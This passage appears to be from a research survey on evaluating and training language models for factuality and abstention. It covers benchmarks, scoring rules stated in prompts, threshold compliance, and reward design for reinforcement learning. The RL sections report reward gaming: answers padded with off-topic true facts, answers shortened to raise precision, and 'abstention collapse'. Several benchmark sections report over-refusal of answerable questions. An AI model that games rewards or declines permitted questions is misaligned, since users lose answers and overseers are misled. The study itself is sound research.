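The most demanding assumption is that new prompts and answers resemble the calibration set. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested violations of this assumption in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* When they calibrated the filter on claims by GPT-4 and used it on answers by Qwen3-4B, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones also broke the guarantee. Including enough false claims in the calibration set restored the guarantee but left many more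 of the filtered answers empty.

An empty answer has no wrong claims, so it satisfies the guarantee. Chen and colleagues found that filtering to a strict target left few true claims. They propose reporting the share of answers that still contain a claim, the error rate among those answers, and the share of answers that contain enough correct information to answer the question. These figures serve the same purpose for filtered text as coverage does for short answers.

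### Declining too often

A test with only unanswerable questions cannot detect a model that declines to answer too often. *Score Calculation*, from the German research center Helmholtz HZI, describes a test with questions about 200 invented species. A refusal earns three points, an answer the model describes as limited earns two, and a claim of extensive knowledge earns none. A model that refuses every question gets the maximum score, although it would be useless for questions about real species.

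*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. One unanswerable question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines, and abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. In the sample that *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) took from the benchmark, 44.7% of the questions were unanswerable, so a model that always declined would have perfect recall but a precision of only 0.45.

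Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the models they were built from. In one pair, reasoning training raised average accuracy from 0.78 to 0.81 but lowered abstention recall from 0.66 to 0.46. In the other, accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.80 while abstention recall fell from 0.71 to 0.43. Abstention precision was close to 1 on most datasets, so the models of that time rarely declined questions they should have answered.

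Later tests also find that reasoning can reduce abstention. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which gave models instructions for robots, found that models in the GPT 5.4 family abstained less at higher reasoning levels. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models 700 answerable questions about the game Minecraft and 300 about features added after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Without access to documents, 8 of the 13 models whose reasoning could be turned on or off admitted ignorance significantly less often with it on, and none did so more often.

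In many of the cases where models no longer abstained, they instead denied that the new feature existed. Thakur and colleagues don't count such a denial as an abstention, because the model can't know that the feature doesn't exist. When they did count denials as abstentions, their finding about reasoning changed. They publish three figures side by side: the share of unanswerable questions a model declines, the share of answerable questions it attempts, and its accuracy on the answerable questions it attempts.

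Some recent models decline too much. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents on questions about satellite images. On questions without enough evidence, GPT-6 Astra abstained in all 36 runs, and GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each abstained in 35, so the three would have nearly tied on a test with only those questions. But on questions that required recognizing something in the images, Astra abstained in 38.8% of runs, compared with 4.6% for Sol and 4.2% for Opus. In 95% of those abstentions, Astra had not looked at an image.

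The mix of questions can also change a ranking. In *MARO* (2026), a test on Korean policy reports, one system refused all 10 unanswerable questions but also 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones. Two other systems scored about 0.10 higher on the answerable questions but slightly lower on all 100. The differences are within the margin of error, but they show why evaluators should publish separate results for the two kinds of question.

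In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with an option to abstain, then asked the same questions again with the right answer replaced by a wrong one. The last column below is calculated from their published rates and is approximate.

| Model | Declined, right answer present (%) | Declined, right answer removed (%) | Accuracy when attempted, right answer present (%) |
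|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0 | 74.1 | 92 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 46.9 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4 | 10.3 | 59 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2 | 2.1 | 58 |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 points on average across the eight models, and the increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable. How often a model abstained therefore depended much more on its general tendency to do so than on whether a right answer was available. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic expert reviewed them, so some of the answers marked as right may be wrong.

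Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the right answer is present, even if the model would have guessed wrong. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* notes a similar limitation in AbstentionBench, which doesn't separate questions nobody could answer from questions that are too hard for the model. Whether Astra declined too often depends on how heavily errors are penalized. When the right answer is present, Astra's gain over always abstaining at $t = 0.5$ is about 0.16, twice Sol's 0.08. Below a threshold of about 0.37, Sol's extra correct answers outweigh its extra errors, so Sol does better than Astra.

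## Stating the scoring rule in the prompt and checking that models follow it

Benchmark prompts usually don't state the penalty for wrong answers, so rescoring models' replies at several penalties can't show how the models would have answered if the prompts had stated those penalties. Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to the question. They call a question that states the rule an open rubric and one that omits it a closed rubric.

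### The wording of an open rubric

An evaluator could make net score an open rubric by explaining in the prompt that a correct answer receives 1 and an incorrect one −1, "hence abstain if <50% likely to be correct". For plain accuracy, the prompt would explain that only correct answers earn credit, "so make your best guess if unsure".

In their own experiment, Kalai and colleagues gave credit for abstaining. Moon reused their wording. At a threshold of 0.75, it begins "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and adds that an abstention counts as 75% correct. This wording includes the threshold. If a rule gives only the marks, such as a 3-point deduction for an error, the model has to work out that it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

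When the prompt states the scoring rule (an open rubric), a cautious model doesn't have to lose accuracy, because it can guess when errors aren't penalized. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of SimpleQA's questions when the prompt contained no scoring rule, but only 1.5% when the prompt made clear that there was no penalty for errors.

### Four models and a consistency check

Kalai and colleagues wanted to know whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. In February 2026 they ran SimpleQA's 4,326 questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have successors. The method was a consistency check in which the model answers each question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it says "I don't know".

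The table shows the average score per question, first without the check and then with it.

| Model | L = 0, rule unstated | L = 1, rule unstated | L = 0, rule stated | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
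| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the prompt doesn't state a rule, the check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. The error share is accuracy minus net score, so the first two columns also show how many errors the check prevents. With the check, Gemini gave 10 fewer right answers per 100 questions (accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61) and 19 fewer wrong ones (the error share fell from 0.28 to 0.09).

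When the prompt states the rule, every model scores higher with the check at all four penalties in the experiment (0, 1, 3 and 9). At $L = 1$, however, the check also helps when the prompt omits the rule, so the penalty alone is enough to make the check worthwhile. For Gemini, any penalty above about half a mark would be enough.

At $L = 0$, errors carry no penalty and abstaining is pointless, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check by having the model pick the better of its two answers. The gains of 0.01 to 0.02 in that column come from this second attempt at the question, and the original check might still have lowered accuracy. The replacement is fair in the sense that a system can switch procedures only if it knows the rule. But the experiment then compares two different methods at $L = 0$, and only one of them reduces hallucination by abstaining.

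Stating the rule also helped the models without the check. At $L = 1$, GPT-5's net score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception, but still not enough. At $L = 3$ and $L = 9$, all four scored below zero without the check, so always abstaining would have scored higher. Kalai and colleagues describe this as strong overconfidence. Newer models may do better, as Claude Fable 5.2 does on AA-Omniscience, though that benchmark uses different questions.

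### Whether abstention follows the threshold

A model that declines more questions after reading a rule may be applying the threshold, or it may simply be responding to the mention of abstaining. In November 2026 Moon published a set of tests to tell the two apart. They are based on three requirements for following a stated threshold profitably:

1. The model can abstain.
2. It compares the threshold with a probability of being correct.
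3. It has a usable estimate of that probability and uses it.

Moon tested 12 checkpoints, three training stages from each of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The short factual questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA. Some prompts contained only the rule, and others added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the percentage of 500 questions that the checkpoints declined to answer, averaged over all 12.

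| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should also have increased abstention, but it lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 without it. An evaluator who saw only the 91% figure could easily conclude that the models were following a strict rule.

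An abstention rate above 90% has little room to rise, but the same change in threshold added at most 3.4 points even in four other models that declined 38% to 66% of the questions with the line. Wording made a much larger difference. At a threshold of 0.75, without the line, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and a sentence that allowed abstention without giving a threshold produced 55%.

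An average rate can also hide contradictions, because a question that the model starts declining cancels out one that it starts answering. Moon therefore followed each question across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. A model that applies the rule and declines a question at 0.5 must estimate its chance of being right at 50% or less, so it should also decline that question at 0.9. Without the "I abstain" line, the checkpoints at least once declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one for an average of 13.5% of the questions, and the worst checkpoint did so for 40.1%. Chance variation could explain some of these reversals, or the stated threshold might have changed the model's estimate.

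With the line, reversals were rare, affecting 0.2% to 7.6% of questions. This is only weak evidence of compliance, because a model that declines everything also passes the test. The final version of OLMo 3 came close to that, as 483 of the 500 questions fell below its apparent cutoff at 0.5. When it had to answer those questions, it got 32% right, so declining was reasonable for the average question, but it also declined many that it could have answered correctly.

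To test the second requirement separately, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, gave the rule and asked whether to answer or abstain. At a stated 70%, a model that follows the rule answers when the threshold is 0.5 and abstains when it is 0.9. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, reached 0.46 and 0.31. Yet on ordinary questions with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. A model that can apply a threshold to a stated probability may therefore still fail to apply one to its own uncertainty.

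### Rules that give only the marks

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from several developers, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Their framework, RiskEval, uses questions from Humanity's Last Exam, graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The prompt included the scoring rule, which gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "ABSTAIN" and a penalty of between 0.1 and 100 for an error. Models also had to state their confidence, but the prompt did not include the confidence threshold that the penalty implied.

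The models answered nearly every question whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence stayed about the same. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to abstain made no real difference. GPT-5-nano is an extreme case. On GPQA Diamond, its stated confidence averaged about 68%, but at penalties of 10 or more it should have answered only when it was at least 91% sure. Its decisions matched its stated confidence on just 0.5% of the questions.

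*I-CALM*, by Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), also varied the reward for abstaining. The prompt listed the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know", and the model had to state its confidence. If the model abstained, it then had to give its best guess, which shows whether the abstention withheld an error or a correct answer.

If a right answer earns 1, an error costs $\beta$ and an abstention earns $\gamma$, answering pays when

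$$p > \frac{\beta+\gamma}{1+\beta}$$

The table applies this formula to some of GPT-5 mini's results on 14,267 PopQA questions. The first and fourth rows come from prompts that gave no points for abstaining, which the formula treats as zero.

| Cost of an error | Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Questions answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 87.8 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 76.7 |
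| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 73.7 |
| 1 | none | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 68.8 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 68.9 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 68.2 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 64.8 |

When the penalty for an error was 1 point, adding a small reward for abstaining lowered coverage by 16 points, and quadrupling that reward lowered it by only 4 more. The model also answered more questions at an implied threshold of 0.5 than at 0.2, because only the 0.2 prompt offered points for abstaining. These results fit Moon's interpretation that whether a prompt rewards abstention at all matters more than how large the reward is.

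Zong and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini withheld answers at almost the same rates when they made the penalty for an error 100 times larger. With a penalty of 1 and a reward of 0.4, the model withheld 48% of the answers that would have been wrong and 10% of those that would have been right. With a penalty of 100, which implies a confidence threshold above 0.99 for answering, it withheld 47% and 9%.

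General wording again mattered more than the size of the payoffs. Adding five principles, such as always telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence, lowered coverage by 12 percentage points at the standard payoffs. Zong and colleagues also tried a prompt that set no payoffs and told models to say "I don't know" if they truly didn't know. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29%, and Llama-3-8B 0.2%. Llama gets about 30% right when it attempts nearly all of them, so the instruction made it withhold almost every answer it would have gotten right.

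### Which questions to decline and how many

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found evidence that models' uncertainty does affect whether they answer, although the studies above might suggest otherwise. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple choice with four options and measured GPT-4o's confidence as the probability it gave to the option it chose. Then they asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or any other factor in the analysis. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. This threshold was measured with a cautious prompt, which warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

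To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They took the difference between its average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted this difference while the model answered new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed most strongly toward low confidence and 7.0% of the time when pushed most strongly toward high confidence. However, they had defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and that of the abstention option, so the alteration may have acted partly on the tendency to abstain.

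GPT-4o also used its confidence inefficiently. It got 63.7% right when it had to answer every question, and only 69.1% of those it answered when it declined more than half. It could have done much better by declining the questions it was least confident about, since a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time.

In a final test, the prompt told each model to rate its confidence silently and to answer only if that confidence was above a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. But Moon points out that GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. It should have declined none, because the most probable of four options always has a probability of at least 25%.

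How models responded to the threshold also depended on the prompt's wording. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it had abstained only 4% of the time when abstention was first available. The results therefore show what these models can do with a suitable prompt, which may be more than they do with the first prompt an evaluator writes.

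To follow a scoring rule, a model has to rank questions by its chance of answering correctly and abstain below the cutoff that the rule sets. GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini both ranked questions this way to some extent. Most of the answers that GPT-5 mini withheld were wrong, but GPT-4o also declined many questions that it had answered correctly when it had to answer. The five studies disagree mainly about whether models move their cutoff in response to the rule. Most of the models that Kalai and colleagues and Kumaran and colleagues tested did, while those in the other three studies hardly moved it.

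One likely reason is that the first two studies stated the threshold directly, whereas Wang and colleagues and Zong and colleagues left the model to derive it from the points. That can't be the whole explanation, because Moon's models were also given the threshold. Those models were small, and on another set of questions none of the four final versions abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75. The studies also used different questions, so settling the matter would require testing the same models on the same questions with both kinds of rule.

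### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model ranks its answers well but puts the cutoff in the wrong place, a separate program can release only the answers whose confidence is above the threshold. Coverage then can't rise as the threshold rises, but the score may still be poor.

Moon's program asked the model whether its answer was correct, took the probability of a yes, and adjusted it using questions with known answers. At a threshold of 0.5, the program gained 0.067 more per question than the models' own decisions did with the "I abstain" line. This advantage fell to 0.004 at a threshold of 0.75, which is within the margin of error, and was 0.006 at 0.9.

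These gains also required adjusting the confidence on questions from the test itself. After an adjustment on TriviaQA, the program answered 29% of the PopQA questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than it would have by always abstaining. After an adjustment on PopQA, it clearly beat the models' own decisions on TriviaQA at 0.5 and roughly tied with them at 0.75. An evaluator who uses such a program needs questions that resemble the test questions and have known answers.

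Wang and colleagues applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence without any adjustment. They divided scores by $1+L$ so that large penalties wouldn't dominate the average. On Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more, the ten models' own decisions scored between −0.86 and −0.52, and the outside threshold raised the scores to between −0.46 and −0.004. Wang and colleagues take these large improvements as evidence that the models have useful confidence signals but don't act on them. But all ten scores are still below zero, so always abstaining would have been better, and much of the improvement must come from answering fewer questions. Stated confidence could also be far too high. GPT-4.1-mini's averaged 91% on a test where it got most questions wrong.

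Applying an outside threshold can also lower scores when a model's stated confidence is too low. GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 81% on GSM8K but was right far more often than that. At high penalties, it scored slightly better by ignoring its stated confidence than it would have by following it.

Zong and colleagues found that, at equal coverage, a cutoff on GPT-5 mini's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own decisions to answer or abstain under their full prompt. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama-3-8B, the models' own decisions were better.

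### When users state no threshold

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics are more realistic, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it has to be before it answers. But they argue that benchmarks with closed rubrics keep models permanently "in exam mode". Students guess on exams but not in ordinary conversation, because they know when they are taking an exam and how it is marked. A benchmark that states its rule would let models make the same distinction, so they could score well on it without guessing everywhere else.

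This is a good argument for changing benchmarks that currently reward guessing. The four-model experiment involved no training, so it did not test whether changing them would make models guess less in ordinary use. Without a stated rule, the models vary widely in how often they decline to answer. The unstated columns of the earlier table imply that Claude Opus 4.5 declined about 33% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro about 1%. For someone choosing a chatbot, that difference may matter more than how well each model follows a stated threshold, since ordinary prompts don't include one.

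Open rubrics are more realistic for companies that build products on a model, which can put a threshold in the standing instructions even if their customers never mention one. A test that includes the same instruction is better evidence for such a company than a test without it.

### What to report

Moon argues that an evaluation with a stated rule should report how often the model abstains, whether its decisions respond consistently to the threshold, and which questions it answers. The other experiments suggest several additions. A full report would include:

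- the abstention rate at each threshold, and also without any rule
- the share of questions that the model declines at one threshold and answers at a higher one
- the accuracy of its answers compared with another way of choosing the same number of questions, such as taking those with the highest confidence
- the score at each threshold next to the score for always abstaining
- the exact prompt, with results for a few paraphrases and for a version that allows abstention without giving a threshold
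- any procedure that changes with the threshold, such as the replacement for the consistency check at $L = 0$

The report should also explain how the grader recognizes an abstention. Without the "I abstain" line, 12.7% of replies from Moon's models stated an abstention in the first sentence. In another 7.7%, the grading model found an abstention that the first sentence didn't state. For one reasoning model, the abstention rate was 20% by the grading model's count and 1% by the first-sentence rule. Such a difference can reverse a conclusion about whether a model follows the scoring rule, so Moon recommends repeating the main comparisons with a second validated method.

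## Using a factuality score as a training reward

Stating a penalty in the prompt does not reliably change a model's answers, but developers can also build the penalty into training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If the scoring has a loophole that the model rarely exploited before this training, the model can learn to exploit it regularly.

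### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by Xilun Chen and colleagues at Meta, applies this method to long answers. The team found that models trained to reason step by step made more unsupported claims than similar models without that training. Across six benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1's precision was 10 points below DeepSeek-V3's, and QwQ-32B's was 13 points below Qwen 2.5 32B's. The team suspects that training on mathematics and code leaves out factuality, and designed a reward to improve Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's factuality.

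Under a simpler reward, a model could raise its precision by writing less, or its claim count by adding true claims about something else. Asked who Leon Wildes is, a model in an early experiment replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and went on to give many correct facts about immigration law. The team's reward therefore has three parts:

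$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\,\log(1+F) + \mu\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the reference answer}]$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the number of all claims, as counted by a faster version of VeriScore. The precision term has an extra 1 in its denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The detail term grows more and more slowly as the number of supported claims rises. The relevance term adds $\mu$ if a language model picks the answer over a reference answer from the model before this training. The table shows the first two terms for answers in which every claim is true.

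| True claims | F/(T+1) | log(1+F) | Sum at λ = 0.01 | Sum at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 3.93 | 1.02 | 1.37 |

Both answers have perfect precision, but the precision term is 0.50 for the one with a single true claim and 0.91 for the one with ten, so the extra 1 in the denominator already discourages very short answers. Adding a claim raises this term on average if the claim's chance of being supported is higher than the term's current value. The detail term lowers the chance required. If 30 of an answer's 40 claims are supported, adding another raises the expected reward if its chance of being supported is above about 73% at $\lambda = 0$, or 65% at $\lambda = 0.1$.

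The team trained models with five versions of the reward. GPT-4o then compared their answers with the untrained model's. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer. All figures are averages over the six benchmarks.

| Terms in the reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
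| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The paper's main results come from the model trained for precision and relevance. Its hallucination rate (the share of claims without support) is 23.1 percentage points lower than the untrained model's, and it makes 23% more supported claims. The detail term was switched off ($\lambda = 0$), so it did not cause the increase in supported claims.

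According to the paper, rewarding precision alone leads to much shorter answers. In this experiment, the total number of claims fell from 45.6 to 40.1, but the number of supported claims rose. The loss of detail is clearer in the preparatory training, where the model learned to imitate the answer with the highest precision out of ten samples. This cut the number of supported claims by a quarter, to 17.5.

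Adding the detail term without the relevance term gave the highest precision and 38.3 supported claims, but these answers had the lowest win rate when GPT-4o judged them. The model had padded them with general statements barely related to the question. F1@K at K = 32, calculated from the averages in the table, would be about 0.85 for this model and 0.78 for the main one. F1@K would therefore rank the model with the lowest win rate first among the five trained models and the model with the highest win rate last.

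The training judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so the main model's win rate with GPT-4o as judge suggests that it did not merely learn the training judge's preferences. But no people checked the answers, and the gain in factuality may be hard to reproduce. On biographies, the paper's averages imply that F1@K at K = 20 rose from about 0.35 to 0.58. When Amatya and colleagues reproduced the method as FactGRPO, the score rose only from 0.37 to 0.40.

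### Preference pairs of similar length

The Meta team also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. The more precise answer is often shorter because it leaves out false statements, so the model can learn to prefer short answers instead of accurate ones.

To limit this, the team sampled ten answers per prompt and chose the pair with the largest difference in precision. The difference had to be more than 0.1, and the better answer's length had to be within 10% of the worse one's. The team dropped prompts without such a pair, which left about 3,700.

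The resulting model had a precision of 67.8% and made 25.7 supported claims per answer, slightly more than the untrained model. But its win rate was only 37.8%. Matching the lengths stops a model from learning that shorter answers are better, but answers of the same length can still differ in how well they address the question.

### Rewarding coverage of a checklist

Li and colleagues reward a model for including particular facts. For each prompt, they sample eight answers from the untrained model, check the claims against Wikipedia, and make a checklist of the supported ones, leaving out duplicates and unimportant facts. During training, each checklist fact is either consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The reward combines three measures:

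- Recall is the share of checklist facts that are consistent with the answer.
- Precision is the number of consistent facts divided by the number that are consistent or contradicted.
- Truthfulness is the average score that a separate model, trained on the checked claims, gives to all the claims in the answer, including those not on the checklist.

The reward also includes smaller terms that favor general quality and penalize answers longer than 850 tokens. Because the checklists exist before training starts, computing the reward requires no searches and takes about 2 seconds per answer, compared with about 11 for FActScore.

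The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B with different weights. LongWiki and Factory are benchmarks for long answers. Recall is defined as in F1@K, with K = 32. The win rate is against the untrained model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Weights (recall, precision, truthfulness) | FActScore (%) | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | Factory win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 46.8 | 0.435 | 0.661 | – |
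| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 48.8 | 0.424 | 0.678 | 81.5 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 61.2 | 0.552 | 0.681 | 65.5 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 69.6 | 0.724 | 0.369 | 15.3 |

A developer who looked only at FActScore would choose the last model, even though it lost nearly half its recall on LongWiki and GPT-4.1 rated it better than the untrained model only 15% of the time.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the model with FActScore as the reward. Precision on LongWiki rose from 0.532 to 0.647, while recall fell from 0.503 to 0.472. Adding a reward for the number of claims raised recall to 0.616, and the checklist reward raised it to 0.663. Li and colleagues write that FActScore rewards consistently sacrifice recall, but recall rose slightly on their two other benchmarks.

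General facts about immigration law would not count toward recall on a checklist about Leon Wildes, but they could still raise the truthfulness average. The checklist also contains only facts that the untrained model produced at least once in eight tries. The reward therefore trains a model to include facts it could already produce, which Li and colleagues say is deliberate.

### Rewards for correct, wrong and declined answers

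On short questions, a reward for accuracy treats wrong answers and abstentions alike. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, instead gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so that the average reward is the net score. (This is Zhepei Wei, not the Wei behind SimpleQA.)

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each sampled answer with the others for the same question. Suppose one sample is "I don't know" and the other is false. If both earn −1, neither is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. With a three-outcome reward, which scores abstention higher than a false answer, "I don't know" scores above average and becomes more likely.

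The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions for which the model also received retrieved documents. All figures are per 100 questions.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Two outcomes (1, −1) | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 20.8 |
| Three outcomes (1, 0, −1) | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 |

The two-outcome reward produced the highest accuracy and almost eliminated abstention. The three-outcome reward halved the errors and lowered correct answers by less than 4 points. Without documents, it reduced errors from 44.5 to 16.3 and correct answers only from 40.1 to 38.7. On MuSiQue, which needs several steps of reasoning, the net score stayed below zero with and without documents, so declining every question would have scored higher.

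Zhepei Wei's team also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 during training, and concluded that 0 gives the best balance because it led to the highest net score. But net score also counts abstentions as 0, which favors that choice. If each abstention earned half a mark in the evaluation, the model trained with 0.5 would lead by about 52 to 49. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining can reduce errors considerably without a large loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

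*TIAR* (2026) objects that the 1, 0, −1 reward sets the threshold for answering at 0.5, however hard the questions are. It proposes an abstention reward that runs from 1, when all the model's attempts at a question fail, to −1, when all succeed. This strengthens the signal on very easy and very hard questions, but the threshold stays at 0.5, because answering and abstaining both earn 0 on average when half of the attempts succeed.

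A developer can change the threshold by changing the penalty for errors. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics problems for each of five penalties. The table shows three of these penalties, and its last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Penalty in training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 10 |
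|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | about 0 | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.2 | **81** | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 60 | **35** |

Training with a penalty of 1 removed almost half of the errors but also lost one correct answer per 100 problems. Each of these models scores best under the penalty it was trained with. In the full comparison, that was true for three of the five penalties, and for the other two, models trained with neighboring penalties had close scores.

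Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model to adjust to a penalty in the prompt, which would be more convenient than using five separate models. It responded only weakly to the penalty and did not match the separate models. Moon trained a small model on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and it answered fewer questions at a threshold of 0.3 than at the stricter 0.5.

### Collapse into always declining

Too high a penalty can teach a model to decline everything. This happened in another experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues, which gave a smaller model logic puzzles with a penalty of 20. *KARL* (2026) calls this "abstention collapse" and finds that the groups with the most influence on abstention contain only errors and abstentions, so abstaining always scores higher than an error.

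Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on 40% of its training questions and a 20% chance on the others. A correct answer earns 1 mark and an error loses 3. Answering everything averages −1 mark per question, declining everything averages 0, and answering only the easy questions averages 0.32. If training first makes the model more likely to decline both easy and hard questions, the average reward rises from −1 toward 0. But the model then rarely answers the easy questions, so it gets little evidence that answering them earns more than declining.

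Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyze this mathematically. If a model answers with probability $a$ and answering earns $m$ marks on average, the force that training exerts on the log-odds of answering is

$$a(1-a)\,m$$

The factor $a(1-a)$ is 0.25 at $a = 0.5$ but only about 0.001 at $a = 0.001$. Training usually also penalizes a model for moving too far from its original behavior, which should pull it back. Che and colleagues prove that the same factor weakens this penalty's effect, so it shrinks along with the effect of the reward.

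They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. On 500 other questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, in all three runs. When they made it answer, it still got 94 to 97% right. In a control experiment that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, so the hard questions had caused the drop.

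A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps and then recovered, but this was a single run.

The training algorithm can also change the effective penalty without the developer noticing. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each sample's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight samples is an answer and the other seven are abstentions, the answer's adjusted score is 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for an error is 1 mark or 9. When answers are this rare, every penalty acts like a penalty of 1, and the model learns to answer when its chance of being right is above 0.5.

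Che and colleagues attribute TruthRL's success to its penalty, which was already 1, and to training questions on which answering everything probably did not lose marks on average. But TruthRL also collapsed when Zhepei Wei's team used a simple rule-based program instead of a language model to grade its answers. The published figures imply that the resulting model answered 3.6% of questions wrongly and essentially none correctly, and declined the rest.

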